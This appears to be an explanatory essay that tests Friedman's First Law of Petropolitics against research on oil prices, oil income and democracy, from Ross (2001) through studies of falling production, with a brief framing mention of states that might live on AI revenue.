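# Friedman's First Law of Petropolitics and its use as an analogy for states that live on AI revenue

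## What did Friedman claim, and why should oil money weaken freedom?

The First Law of Petropolitics holds that in certain oil states, the oil price and the pace of freedom "always move in opposite directions." Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, proposed it in the May/June 2006 issue of *Foreign Policy*, after several years of rising oil prices. The idea builds on older political science research into why so many oil exporters are autocracies. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have drawn on the same research to ask how a government would treat its people if its money came from AI systems rather than from their work.

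### The law and the cases behind it

The law covers only what Friedman called petrolist states, which depend on oil for most of their exports or GDP and have weak institutions or authoritarian governments. Friedman named thirteen: Angola, Azerbaijan, Chad, Egypt, Equatorial Guinea, Iran, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Uzbekistan and Venezuela. Britain, Norway and the United States fall outside the law because, in Friedman's view, they had solid democratic institutions and varied economies before they found oil.

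The condition about institutions matters because oil dependence alone would not pick out the same group of states. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, put Norway's fuel exports at about 13 percent of GDP in 1995, a little above the latest figure available for Iran, 12 percent in 1983. But the condition also makes the law harder to test. If a petrolist state built strong institutions during a price slump, it would no longer count as petrolist, even though the change would be excellent evidence for Friedman.

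Friedman claimed that a rising oil price weakens elections, courts, opposition parties, the press and free speech, and makes rulers care less about what foreigners think of them. When the price falls, he argued, those rulers have to tolerate more opposition and build the laws and schools that let citizens compete and start companies.

The excerpt of Friedman's article in Resilience's *Politics & economics* (2006) opens with the observations that led him to the law. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, had called the Holocaust a myth, and Hugo Chávez of Venezuela had told Tony Blair to go to hell. Friedman wondered whether either would have talked that way if oil had been $20 a barrel instead of $60. Bahrain was the first Arab Gulf state that expected to run out of oil. It was also the first to hold a free election in which women could vote and stand, the first to overhaul its labour laws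 to rely less on foreign workers, and the first to sign a free trade agreement with the United States. Lebanon, which Friedman considered the Arab world's only real democracy, had no oil at all.

Only Friedman's remarks about Ahmadinejad and Chávez concern the price of oil, and they are more about rhetoric than freedom. His Bahrain example is about dwindling reserves, and his Lebanon example compares Lebanon with its neighbours.

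In the NPR interview *Friedman on Petropolitics and Global Corruption*, host Robert Siegel objected that the rest of West Africa was hardly more democratic than oil-rich Nigeria. Friedman granted that he was "pushing this very hard" and offered Botswana as an example of a long-lived African democracy without oil. Botswana is an awkward example because it tops Ross's list of states that rely on nonfuel minerals, which made up 35 percent of its GDP. Ross found that such minerals are associated with less democracy, much as oil is.

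To quantify the hunch, Friedman asked the magazine's editors for graphs of four countries. In *Friedman's First Law fails*, Steve Townsend (2009) later worked out what each one plotted against the oil price. Venezuela's graph used the average of two ratings by the organisation Freedom House from 1986 to 2005, and Russia's used only a Freedom House score for the electoral process from 1998 to 2005. The other two graphs used measures of economic freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. Nigeria's showed property rights and the legal system from 1980 to 2003, and Iran's showed freedom to trade with foreigners from 1995 to 2003. So two of the four graphs did not show political freedom, and Townsend found other faults in them.

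Friedman also matched oil prices to events, and The Wilson Quarterly's *The Crude Toll* cites some of his examples. Independent newspapers flourished in Nigeria when oil was near $23 a barrel, and the authorities postponed local elections indefinitely as the price climbed towards $30.

Friedman admits in the article that his graphs are not a laboratory experiment, that he means them to back up a hunch and start a discussion, and that readers will find exceptions. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the words "law" and "always". On NPR he joked that the law was Newtonian physics, but when Siegel asked how anyone measures freedom, he spoke of a "rough correlation", which is the version of the claim worth testing.

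### How to rate a regime

Most research on oil and democracy uses one of two ratings. One comes from Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, and covers every year since 1972. When Friedman wrote, Freedom House rated each country's political rights and civil liberties separately, from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). According to Freedom House's *FAQ*, analysts now answer 25 questions worth up to four points each, for a maximum of 40 points on political rights and 60 on civil liberties.

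Freedom House (2026) concedes that some subjectivity is unavoidable. Its analysts start from the previous year's score and typically change it only when an event justifies it, such as a crackdown on the media. The scores therefore tend to move in steps, while the oil price moves every day. They could easily fail to reflect a real but gradual effect of the price.

The other rating is the Polity score. Ross used a version from the political scientists Ted Gurr and Keith Jaggers. It is narrower, covering how a country chooses its chief executive, whether people outside the elite can win the office, and whether anyone can hold the executive to account. A government could therefore probably close many newspapers without changing the country's score much. The score is calculated by subtracting a 0–10 autocracy score from a 0–10 democracy score, which gives a scale from −10 to 10.

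### Rents and rentier states

Oil prices are supposed to affect elections through rent, which is the income from controlling a scarce resource beyond what is needed to bring it into production. Suppose a barrel costs $10 to produce, including a normal return for investors. If the price triples from $20 to $60 a barrel, the owner's rent grows fivefold, from $10 to $50. In most oil states, the government takes a large part of this rent.

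A rentier state gets much of its revenue from resource rents instead of from taxing its citizens' work and business. Ross credits the modern meaning of the term to Hussein Mahdavy, who wrote about Iran in 1970. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states whose rents come from abroad, go straight to the government, and involve only a few people in their production. The last condition separates oil from a crop like coffee. A coffee harvest employs a large share of the population, and growers and traders receive the money before the state can tax it. Oil, by contrast, has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and four other states in the region.

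The resource curse is the broader idea that resource-rich countries tend to have worse government, slower growth or more war than comparable countries, though researchers still dispute it. Friedman's law concerns the political part, that such countries tend to be less democratic.

### What Ross tested

Specialists on the Middle East had argued for decades that oil keeps autocrats in power. Their own region was a poor place to check, because nearly all of its oil-rich governments had been authoritarian since independence. Ross instead took 113 states across the world, from 1971 to 1997, and estimated how each one's Polity score (rescaled to run from 0 to 10) depended on conditions five years before:

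Regime(t) = a + b₁·Oil(t−5) + b₂·Minerals(t−5) + b₃·log Income(t−5) + b₄·Islam + b₅·OECD + b₆·Regime(t−5) + year effects

Oil means fuel exports, including gas and coal, as a percentage of GDP. Income is GDP per person, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks the rich industrial countries. Because the model includes the earlier regime score, the other coefficients largely reflect change in the score over the five years.

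The coefficient on Oil was −0.035. An increase in fuel exports of ten percentage points of GDP was associated with a democracy score about a third of a point lower, and a state as reliant as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Food and other farm exports had no such effect, which fits the rentier theory. The result held when Ross controlled for the distinctive features of the Arabian Peninsula, although the coefficient shrank by about 60 percent.

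Oil appeared to do more damage in poor countries. In Ross's example, a country of 20 million people discovers a field worth $10 billion a year in exports. If its initial income is $800 a head, it loses 0.93 points. At $8,000 a head it loses 0.16, because new income itself favours democracy in the model and the oil is smaller relative to the economy. This gives some support to Friedman's exemption for Norway and Britain, though Ross distinguishes countries by wealth and Friedman by institutions.

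Friedman took this article as a foundation and proposed to go a step further, but his law goes well beyond Ross's evidence. Ross wrote five years before the law appeared and measured reliance on oil exports, which goes up when the price rises but also when a country drills more wells or its factories close. Ross also reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant in a model with fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time so that lasting differences between countries cannot drive the result. The main finding therefore depends heavily on differences between countries, whereas Friedman's law is about changes over time within a single country.

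### How oil money might do it

Friedman also took a list of mechanisms from Ross. Ross tested each one by adding a measure of it to the model. If oil works partly through low taxes, for example, the coefficient on oil should shrink once the model includes taxes.

The best-known mechanism is the taxation effect. A government with enough oil money can tax its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little have less reason to demand a say in how the money is spent. The theory is based on early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted taxes faced demands for representation. Friedman reversed the slogan of the American Revolution to "no representation without taxation." In Ross's data, states that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes were more democratic, and including taxes cut the oil coefficient by 17 percent. But the tax effect vanished when Ross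 measured democracy two or three years after the tax figures instead of one, which is odd for a theory based on centuries of bargaining between kings and parliaments. John Waterbury, whom Ross cites as a sceptic, argued that heavy taxation in the Middle East had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy.

Governments also use oil money to buy support through public jobs, subsidies and patronage. Higher government consumption was associated with less democracy, and the association remained after three years, but government consumption accounted for only 7 percent of the oil coefficient.

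A state with a large enough budget can go further and prevent independent groups from forming. It can absorb the business class, or fund official associations that crowd out free ones. Scholars disagree about how deliberate this is. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against local business owners in Libya, while Kiren Chaudhry wrote that Middle Eastern governments of the 1970s set out to destroy independent civic institutions. Ross had no direct measure of such groups, so he used the size of government as a stand-in. Larger governments were associated with less democracy, but controlling for government size did not change the oil coefficient. Ross counted this as consistent with the theory, but the coefficient should have shrunk if oil weakened democracy in this way, so the result is no evidence that it does.

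Oil money can also pay for repression. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone, but their government can afford more soldiers and police. In the Republic of Congo, the oil boom of the 1990s paid for a special presidential guard. Across countries, Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their militaries, and including that spending reduced the oil coefficient by 6 percent. But the number of soldiers had no significant link to oil, and including it made the oil coefficient larger.

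The last mechanism, the modernisation effect, works through society rather than the state. Economic growth usually moves people into cities, schools and specialised jobs, which produces a public that can organise and bargain. Growth from oil may not bring these changes. Ronald Inglehart, one of the theorists Ross drew on, observed that if getting rich were enough to produce democracy, "Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies". Ross found some support for this effect in figures on industrial and service jobs, but none in figures on schooling, life expectancy or urbanisation. The evidence that oil holds back the growth of specialised jobs was also weak.

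Ross called the tests of the mechanisms "suggestive, not conclusive", because the data had gaps and overrepresented richer, more democratic countries. Even when the tests supported a mechanism, it left most of the association between oil and autocracy unexplained.

### Three claims in one law

Friedman's argument runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

Friedman's law itself is the claim that, within a given petrolist state, freedom declines when the oil price rises and recovers when the price falls. Testing it requires comparing the same country at different prices, and the effect should appear whether the price rises or falls.

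The income claim is that oil income helps autocracies last. Oil income is the value of the oil a country produces, so it depends on quantity as well as price. A monarchy that is just as unfree at $20 a barrel as at $100 is evidence against the price claim but not against the income claim, which is closer to what Ross defended in later work. Friedman's favourite historical example, the Soviet Union running out of money, also fits the income claim, and it would hold even if Soviet freedoms had never followed the oil price from year to year. In *The Green Revolution(s)*, Friedman quoted Yegor Gaidar, a deputy prime minister of Russia in the early 1990s, who estimated that the Soviet Union lost about $20 billion a year after Saudi Arabia stopped supporting the oil price in 1985. Friedman used the example again in *Fatal addiction* (2022), a column on the war in Ukraine.

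The incentive claim is that oil prices change what rulers need from their citizens. When oil is cheap, Friedman wrote in *The Green Revolution(s)*, leaders "have to educate and unleash their people"; when it is expensive, they need only a pipe in the ground. The World Bank's *First law of petropolitics* reports an example that Cho Khong of the oil company Shell gave at a forum. Indonesia reformed most, and brought technocrats into office, when oil prices were lowest. Khong preferred to speak of "political reform" rather than freedom, a useful distinction because a dictator can appoint good economists without allowing a fair election.

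The incentive claim is easy to confuse with the taxation effect, but it concerns what rulers need rather than what citizens demand. Ross's tests barely address it, and one of his two readings of the schooling results even counts against it. On that reading, oil governments may spend generously on education and health care as part of buying off dissent, so a ruler with no economic use for an educated public may still pay for one.

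## Do freedom and the oil price move in opposite directions?

In most of the states Friedman named, freedom and the oil price do not consistently move in opposite directions. Townsend, then a doctoral student at the University of Sydney, calculated a correlation coefficient, r, for each of Friedman's four graphs. The coefficient is −1 when two series move in exactly opposite directions, +1 when they move exactly together and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the law holds, r should be clearly negative.

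### Friedman's own cases

Venezuela shows how much the result depends on choices about the data. Friedman plotted freedom from 1986 to 2005 against the oil price in each year's dollars, which gives a correlation of −0.60. The chance of getting a correlation that strong from unrelated numbers is about 0.4 percent. But inflation makes an old barrel look cheaper than it was. In constant dollars, the correlation for the same years shrinks to −0.26, which could easily be chance. Over the longer period from 1972 to 2006, it turns positive, at +0.32. The extra years include the oil boom of the 1970s, when Venezuela was one of South America's few democracies. If freedom is given one to four years to respond to the price, the correlation rises to between +0.45 and +0.57, even further from the negative one Friedman's law predicts.

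Nigeria's graph shows an almost perfect negative correlation (r = −0.98), but it has only three data points, for 1980, 1995 and 2003. Adding the five other years in that period for which Friedman's source had figures weakens the correlation to −0.51. Also adding the 2004 and 2005 figures, which were published too late for Friedman to use, weakens it to −0.25. In Iran's graph, freedom to trade mostly rose and fell with the oil price, so Friedman's own figures give r = +0.79. Five data points are too few to establish much, but these do not support the law.

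Russia does fit the law. From 1991 to 2006, the correlation between freedom and the oil price in constant dollars is −0.71, or −0.78 when freedom is measured a year after the price. For the Soviet Union, though, there is no significant correlation from 1972 to 1990, whatever the delay.

Townsend then tested all thirteen petrolist states, using three measures of freedom (Freedom House, Polity and the Fraser Institute's index of economic freedom) and four delays, which makes 156 possible tests. In 24 of them the correlation was negative and significant at the 90 percent level, which supports the law. In 30 it was significant but positive. Another 66 were inconclusive, and 36 lacked data. Eight of the 24 supporting results come from Russia, but even Russia's results contradict the law at every delay when the measure is economic freedom.

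By chance alone, about 12 of the 120 tests with data should look significant, but 54 did. The oil price may really push these countries in opposite directions, but at least part of the excess is due to a method that produces false positives too easily.

### Why a simple correlation can mislead

Oil prices and freedom ratings both drift in one direction for years at a time, and two drifting series will often correlate even if neither affects the other. Oil became much cheaper between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, while democracy spread through Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Africa. In any country that became more democratic in those years, freedom would tend to correlate negatively with the oil price, even if the country had no oil.

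A single event can also drive both freedom and the oil price. Iran's economic freedom score hit its lowest point in 1980, the same year that oil peaked at about $90 a barrel in 2006 dollars. Townsend points out that the 1979 revolution caused both. Politics in other oil states can move the price too. Ramsay (2011), in *Revisiting the Resource Curse*, notes that traders often bid up oil when a producer looks unstable. Politics also affects supply. Metcalf and Wolfram (2010), in *Cursed Resources?*, found that oil output is more volatile in autocracies than in democracies.

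Researchers must also decide how long to wait for an effect. Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, argue that a single year's ups and downs are unlikely to have lasting effects on institutions, while an increase that lasts a few years might. A researcher who tests several delays and reports only the most favorable result can find support for a false claim.

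Country fixed effects deal with some of these problems by comparing each country with itself. As Martin (2010) puts it in *An oil purse is a curse, of course?*, the resource curse means that Nigeria is less democratic than it would be without oil, not that Nigeria is Britain plus oil. Researchers often add year fixed effects, which remove whatever happened to all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. With both, a study of yearly changes measures whether a country changed more than it usually does, and more than other countries did in the same year.

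Year effects remove anything that changes for all countries at once, including the world oil price. Researchers can leave them out and risk mistaking world trends for effects of oil, or keep them and find a reason why the same price change should matter more in some countries than in others. Much of the disagreement between the larger studies comes from how they handle this problem.

### What the larger studies found

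The most direct test leaves out the year effects. *The First Law of Petropolitics* (Wacziarg, 2012), named after Friedman's claim, compares crude oil prices with democracy ratings from 1961 to 2007. It uses several statistical methods and many groups of countries and periods, and finds "strictly no evidence" for the law. World trends could have distorted this result, but probably in Friedman's favour, because democracy was spreading while oil was getting cheaper. That makes the lack of evidence more telling.

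Brückner, Ciccone and Tesei (2012), in *Oil Price Shocks, Income, and Democracy*, kept the year effects and weighted the price by how much oil a country sells. For each country c and year t from 1960 to 2007, they calculated

Shock(c,t) = Net oil exports(c) × change in log oil price(t)

where net oil exports are a share of GDP, and are negative for a country that imports more than it exports. They then estimated

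Change in Polity(c,t) = a(c) + b(t) + d·Shock(c,t) + error

where a(c) and b(t) are the country and year effects. Friedman's law implies that d should be negative. For price changes over three years, it was +1.22.

If a country's net exports are 10 percent of GDP and the price rises by 10 percent, its Polity score initially goes up by only about 0.012 points. But the scores adjust slowly, and the long-run effect is roughly ten times larger or more. On these figures, a lasting doubling of the oil price would eventually raise the country's score by a little over one point. The proposed explanation is that expensive oil makes exporters richer for a long time, and that lasting income gains favour democracy.

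The same paper also tests Friedman's claim on net oil exporters alone, a group that includes Norway, Britain, Canada and all of his petrolist states except Sudan. Economic growth driven by the oil price was still associated with more democracy, although the estimate was significant only at the 90 percent level. The test assumes that the oil price affects democracy only through GDP, which contradicts rentier theory. The overall finding that d is positive does not depend on that assumption.

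Ramsay reached the opposite conclusion by looking for price changes that the affected countries could not have caused. For 48 oil producers from 1968 to 2002, Ramsay used damage from earthquakes, volcanoes, mudslides, storms and waves in other regions to predict each country's oil income per person, and then estimated how the predicted income related to democracy. A hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, can wreck oil platforms and raise the price of oil, but it should affect Saudi politics only through that price.

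On a Polity scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the coefficient on the log of oil income was −0.36, about eight times as large as in an ordinary regression. At that rate, a 10 percent rise in oil income would lower a country's score by about 0.7 points on the usual scale. Ramsay reports a two-point drop for a 3 percent rise, but the coefficient implies that a drop that large would take a rise of about 32 percent. The effect remained negative and significant when Ramsay left out established democracies, which brings the sample closer to Friedman's.

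The estimate probably does not come from price changes, so it does not strongly support the law. Ramsay's oil income is the world price times a country's production, divided by its population. Every regression includes year effects, which remove the price and leave only differences in production per person. Within a given year, differences in outside disaster damage depend only on which region a country is in. The main results also lack country fixed effects, so the estimate may mostly reflect lasting differences between regions, such as the Middle East's combination of plentiful oil and little democracy. In the version with the most controls, the disasters also predicted oil income too weakly to meet the usual statistical standard.

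### Effects that depend on the regime

The results may conflict because the price matters only under some kinds of government. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) identified the main export commodity of each of 131 countries from 1962 to 2009. It was oil in 30 countries and coffee in 11. Because the prices of different commodities move differently in the same year, they could control for both country and year effects and still estimate the effect of price.

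Caselli and Tesei found that, across all countries, a rise in the price of the main export had no significant effect on the next year's change in the Polity score. When they separated democracies from autocracies, they again found none in democracies, but autocracies became more autocratic. The effect was largest in the mildest autocracies and close to zero in the most entrenched ones. In the long run, a 10 percent price rise lowered the score by 1.65 points in a country that started at −2 and by 0.8 points in one that started at −6.

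Caselli and Tesei explain this pattern by rulers' incentives. More resource income makes office more valuable and pays for the vote-buying or repression that keeps a ruler there. An entrenched autocrat already spends heavily on staying in power, so further spending achieves less. The pattern could also be an artifact of the scale, since a country at −10 cannot fall any further, but it largely held when they excluded countries and years at the scale's limits.

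In Kazakhstan, for example, President Nursultan Nazarbayev introduced strict requirements for registering political parties in 2002, after the oil price had risen by an average of 27 percent a year for three years. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight, and the country's Polity score fell from −4 to −6. El Salvador's score fell from −1 to −6 in 1977, after the price of coffee had risen by an average of 41 percent a year for three years. If El Salvador's case is typical, the effect has less to do with oil than with windfalls that reach a ruling elite.

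Tesei co-wrote both this paper and the one that found that oil price rises are good for democracy, and the later paper suggests how both results could be true. The countries most dependent on oil tend to be the most entrenched autocracies, which hardly change when the price rises. Milder autocracies, which depend less on oil, become harsher. A method that gives the most weight to the biggest exporters and compares countries in the same year could make the entrenched autocracies appear to have moved towards democracy.

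The choice of countries also matters because Brückner and colleagues include importers, for which expensive oil is a loss. Part of their positive result could therefore come from importers becoming less democratic when the price goes up. The time span probably matters less, at least for their study, because they got almost the same estimate for the years before 1987 as for those after.

Caselli and Tesei's finding is the best support for Friedman's law, but it is much narrower than the law. It gives no reason to expect an effect in Saudi Arabia, which is on Friedman's list. The evidence is also fairly thin, since the average effect in autocracies was significant only at the 90 percent level. The model assumes that price rises and falls have equal and opposite effects, so it does not test separately whether freedom recovers when the price drops.

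### Russia, the best case

Russia after 1991 had the strong negative correlation that Friedman predicted. The history makes the link plausible, since oil was cheap under Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin, when the country opened up, and expensive under Vladimir Putin, when it closed again. But the sixteen yearly data points are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only one long fall in the price followed by one long rise.

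In *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Treisman (2010) estimated how much of Russia's political change oil could explain if it had the same effect there as in other countries. By the estimates Treisman used, the value of Russia's oil and gas output fell from $2,207 a head in 1985 to $476 in 1998, then rose to $2,765 in 2006. Treisman applied to these figures the results of a series of regressions, half with country fixed effects, on countries around the world from 1960 to 2005. The fall in income after 1985 predicts a gain of 0.5 to 2.4 points on the Polity scale, and the rise after 1998 predicts a loss of 0.6 to 2.8 points. Even the highest estimate explains only a small part of the change from the Soviet Union's score of −7 in 1985 to Russia's score in the early 2000s, which was close to those of Latin America's oil-producing democracies.

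Polity scores largely leave out press freedom, but Treisman also used a study by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, which found that autocracies and imperfect democracies with larger oil reserves have less media freedom. The value of Russia's proven reserves grew more than tenfold between 1998 and 2008. By the study's largest estimate, that increase should have lowered Russia's press freedom by seven points out of 100, roughly the gap between Norway and the United States.

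Russia doesn't look much like a rentier state in Treisman's account, either. Oil and gas supplied about a third of the government's revenue in 2007, compared with more than 70 percent in Kuwait or Bahrain. The government collected taxes worth about 30 percent of GDP, and private companies still produced most of the oil.

These estimates come from other countries, so the oil price could still have had an unusually strong effect in Russia. Gazprom, the gas company that the Kremlin controls, took over critical media outlets, and the state oil company Rosneft absorbed assets of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an oil magnate who had funded the opposition. But these events depended on state control of companies as well as on oil and gas prices. Caselli and Tesei's result also gives Friedman little support here, because they found no effect in democracies, and Russia's Polity score in the early 2000s was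 that of a democracy.

### Prices since 2014

The data in all these studies end by 2009, so they miss the oil price collapse that began in 2014, the pandemic slump and the jump after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. No published test of the price claim seems to cover these swings. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) comes closest, but it is about falling production, not falling prices. Venezuela fits the law poorly in these years, since Nicolás Maduro's government became more authoritarian after the price collapsed.

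The war that the United States launched against Iran in February 2026 has moved the price again. Political Wire's *Oil Prices Could Be Much Higher* (2026) quotes an Associated Press report from September that prices remained volatile but had not more than doubled, which some analysts had warned could happen. The war could easily produce another false correlation like the one from 1979. If Iran's government becomes more repressive while oil is expensive, the war may have caused both the repression and the high price.

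## Does oil income, rather than the oil price, keep autocracies in power?

Oil income probably helps autocracies last, though researchers disagree about how strongly, where and since when. It could do so even if freedom didn't vary with the oil price, because oil-rich governments can often withstand a fall in prices. Most keep funds that they fill when oil is expensive and draw on when it is cheap, and they tend to borrow heavily when prices fall, so their budgets vary less than the price does. Atzori (2013), in *The Relationships between Oil and Autocracy*, argued for going beyond Friedman's law and returning to the theory of the rentier state.

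The income claim is hard to test with fixed effects alone, because they reveal little about countries like Saudi Arabia, whose democracy score hardly changes. Researchers also need to compare such countries with ones that have no oil, but those also differ in religion, region and history.

### Two centuries of data

The best-known case against the resource curse is Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's 2011 article, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* The two political scientists distrusted comparisons between countries for the reason just given, so they collected data going back to 1800 to follow each country over time. They first graphed democracy and resource wealth in 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight, democracy tended to be lower when resource wealth was higher. In 19 the two rose and fell together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern.

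They then pooled 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. In simplified form, their model was

Change in Polity(c,t) = a(c) + b(t) − k·Polity(c,t−1) + d·Oil(c,t−1) + controls + error

where a(c) and b(t) are country and year effects, Polity runs from 0 to 100, and Oil is oil income in thousands of dollars per person. The term k measures how quickly a score returns to its long-run level, and their estimate was about 9 percent of the gap each year. The estimate of d was +0.055, so an extra $1,000 of oil income per person would eventually raise a country's score by d/k, or about 0.6 points out of 100. That is a tiny effect, but it is statistically significant and in the opposite direction to a curse.

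### What changed in the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that there has been a curse, but only since about 1980. They point out that there was almost no oil production for most of the two centuries. Mexico was the first country to produce at least $100 worth per person, in 1918. Only four countries did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006.

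Before the 1970s, foreign companies took most of the rent from oil outside the West. Seven firms, including the forerunners of Exxon, Chevron and BP, controlled production in most exporting countries, along with shipping and marketing. As supplies tightened, governments renegotiated contracts or seized the companies' assets, with seizures peaking between 1973 and 1976. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects autocrats by giving them money, it should have done little to keep them in power before the 1970s.

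The simplest evidence is how often countries became democracies. The table shows the chance of a transition in any one year. It counts countries with more than $100 of oil income per person as oil producers.

| Period | Other countries | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the rates for 1981–2002, an autocracy without oil would have a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with 29 percent for one with oil. For autocracies with more than $500 of oil income per person, the yearly rate of transition to democracy was only 0.74 percent, or 15 percent over the whole period.

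The rate for oil producers hardly changed after 1980, while the rate for other countries more than doubled. Oil producers as a group seem to have missed much of a worldwide wave of democratisation. They fell behind while oil prices were mostly falling, which is when Friedman's law predicts they should become freer.

Andersen and Ross also added a term to Haber and Menaldo's model that lets the effect of oil differ after 1980. The estimate of d for the later years becomes −0.099, which is not quite significant. If the break comes in 1984 instead, the estimate is −0.292 and clearly significant. They found larger effects when they allowed five years, rather than one, for oil to affect the score. In one such model with the 1984 break, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers the score by 4.7 points out of 100, or a little under one point on the usual Polity scale. With a 1980 break, the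 score drops by only one point out of 100, which is not significant. They calculate that oil explains about 4.5 percent of the variation over time in the scores of authoritarian producers, so even if the curse is real, most political change has other causes.

Haber and Menaldo's graphs cannot show whether oil income keeps autocracies in power, because they have no control group. If a country's democracy score rises by ten points while its oil income grows, the graph counts as evidence against a resource curse, even if similar countries without oil gained thirty. Haber and Menaldo also compared each oil state with neighbours that did not rely on resources. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change in 1980, it became more negative after that year in all four versions they tried, and the change was statistically significant in three.

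But they tested only whether the effect changed around a certain date. They did not measure when each government took control of its oil, and they admit that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. Oil-rich autocracies might have resisted a democratic wave just as well in the 1950s if there had been one.

The result also depends on which years are included. Blanco and colleagues reran the model and got a long-run effect after 1980 of −1.14 points for each $1,000 of oil income per person. When they used only the data from after 1980, the effect became +0.75, and was again significant. In partial defence of Andersen and Ross, the shorter sample with country fixed effects compares each oil state only with itself after 1980, so it loses the contrast with the years before nationalisation. Much of the remaining variation in oil income comes from the price, which makes this closer to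 a test of Friedman's claim. Even so, the change of sign makes the result weak evidence on its own.

Blanco and colleagues also ran their own test on 61 oil producers from 1974 to 2008, leaving out countries such as Norway that were already full democracies. They estimated the long-run effect of oil rents separately for each country and then averaged the results. The average effect was not significant for Polity, civil liberties or political rights. But the method needs scores that change, so the Polity test excludes nine countries whose scores never did, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Libya. This removes cases that fit the income claim, which predicts that autocracies with oil income will stay autocracies.

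### Keeping the countries that never change

Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, found a way to keep such countries in the data. They argue that oil need not make a country less democratic than it already is, since it can help a ruler simply by preventing a transition. They therefore classified each country in each year as a democracy or an autocracy, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Of these, 58 were always autocracies and 25 always democracies, and country fixed effects would have removed all 83 from the analysis. Their model, again simplified, was

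Probability of democracy(c,t) = Λ(a + b₁·Dependence + b₂·Democracy + b₃·Dependence × Democracy + controls)

where everything on the right is from the year before, and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dependence is income from oil and other minerals as a share of GDP. Democracy is 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy, so the effect of dependence is b₁ in an autocracy and b₁ + b₃ in a democracy. The estimates were −5.13 for b₁ and +4.88 for b₃. Resources therefore make an autocracy much less likely to democratise, but in a democracy the two terms almost cancel out.

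Suppose an autocracy has a 5 percent chance of being a democracy next year. If resources make up about 5 percent of its GDP, as in Egypt, doubling that share cuts the chance by 24 percent, to 3.8 percent. If they make up 25 percent, doubling the share cuts the chance by 72 percent, to 1.4 percent. Lasting increases have a larger effect, because each year without a transition makes one the next year less likely.

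To keep all the countries in their analysis, Wiens and colleagues used random effects instead of fixed effects. Random effects give valid results only if the lasting, unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to their resource dependence, an assumption Haber and Menaldo doubted. To check it, Wiens and colleagues compared their results with a fixed-effects version and found no significant difference. But the fixed-effects version can use only countries that changed regime at least once, so it leaves out Saudi Arabia.

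The reassuring result for democracies rests on a narrow range of cases. The most resource-dependent democracy in the data was Norway, where resources averaged 7.3 percent of GDP. No democracy has been as dependent as Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, so nobody knows how well democratic institutions would hold up at that level of dependence. According to Wiens and colleagues, Ross's 2012 book *The Oil Curse* also found that oil had made democracies more likely to fail since 1980, though only poor ones.

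Wiens and colleagues also analysed the years before and after 1979 separately, and both sets of results agreed with their main finding. If the curse existed before governments captured most of the rent, nationalisation cannot have created it, though it may have strengthened it.

### When production declines

If oil income protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. Andersen and colleagues tested this on 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then declined for at least ten years. They measured democracy with a Varieties of Democracy index that runs from 0 to 1 and covers fair elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association.

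They used an event study, a method that lines countries up by the date of an event instead of by calendar year. In this case, year 0 is the production peak, whether that was 1974 in Nigeria or 2001 in Oman. The model is

Democracy(c,t) = a(c) + b(t) + β(R) + error

where R is the number of years since the peak, from −10 to 20. Each β shows how far democracy stood above or below its level in the year before the peak, after removing lasting differences between countries and the general trend among the 36. If oil was holding democracy back, the β values should be flat before the peak and rise after it.

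They were nearly zero in every year before the peak. They then climbed to 0.035 after four years, 0.074 after ten and 0.087 after fifteen, a gain of about 9 percentage points. After ten years, 33 of the 36 countries had become more democratic relative to the general trend. Among the 22 that peaked after 1980, the gain after fifteen years was about 13 points. The larger producers in this group gained about 20 points, but there were only six of them, and they did not differ significantly from the smaller producers.

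The changes in between fit rentier theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percent of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while state violence stayed level for a decade and then fell sharply.

Falling production is a better test of the income claim than falling prices, for two reasons. First, a price slump hits every exporter at once, so year effects remove much of it, whereas production in these countries peaked in 23 different years. Second, a ruler can borrow during a slump in the hope that the price will recover, but has less reason to expect that ageing oil fields will. Friedman's example of Bahrain fits this finding well.

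Oil income can rise even as production falls, though. Output per person in Iran, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Nigeria peaked in 1973 or 1974, just as the price soared, so their oil income may well have kept growing. This could partly explain why the gain among countries whose production peaked before 1980 was smaller, at about 8 points, and not significant.

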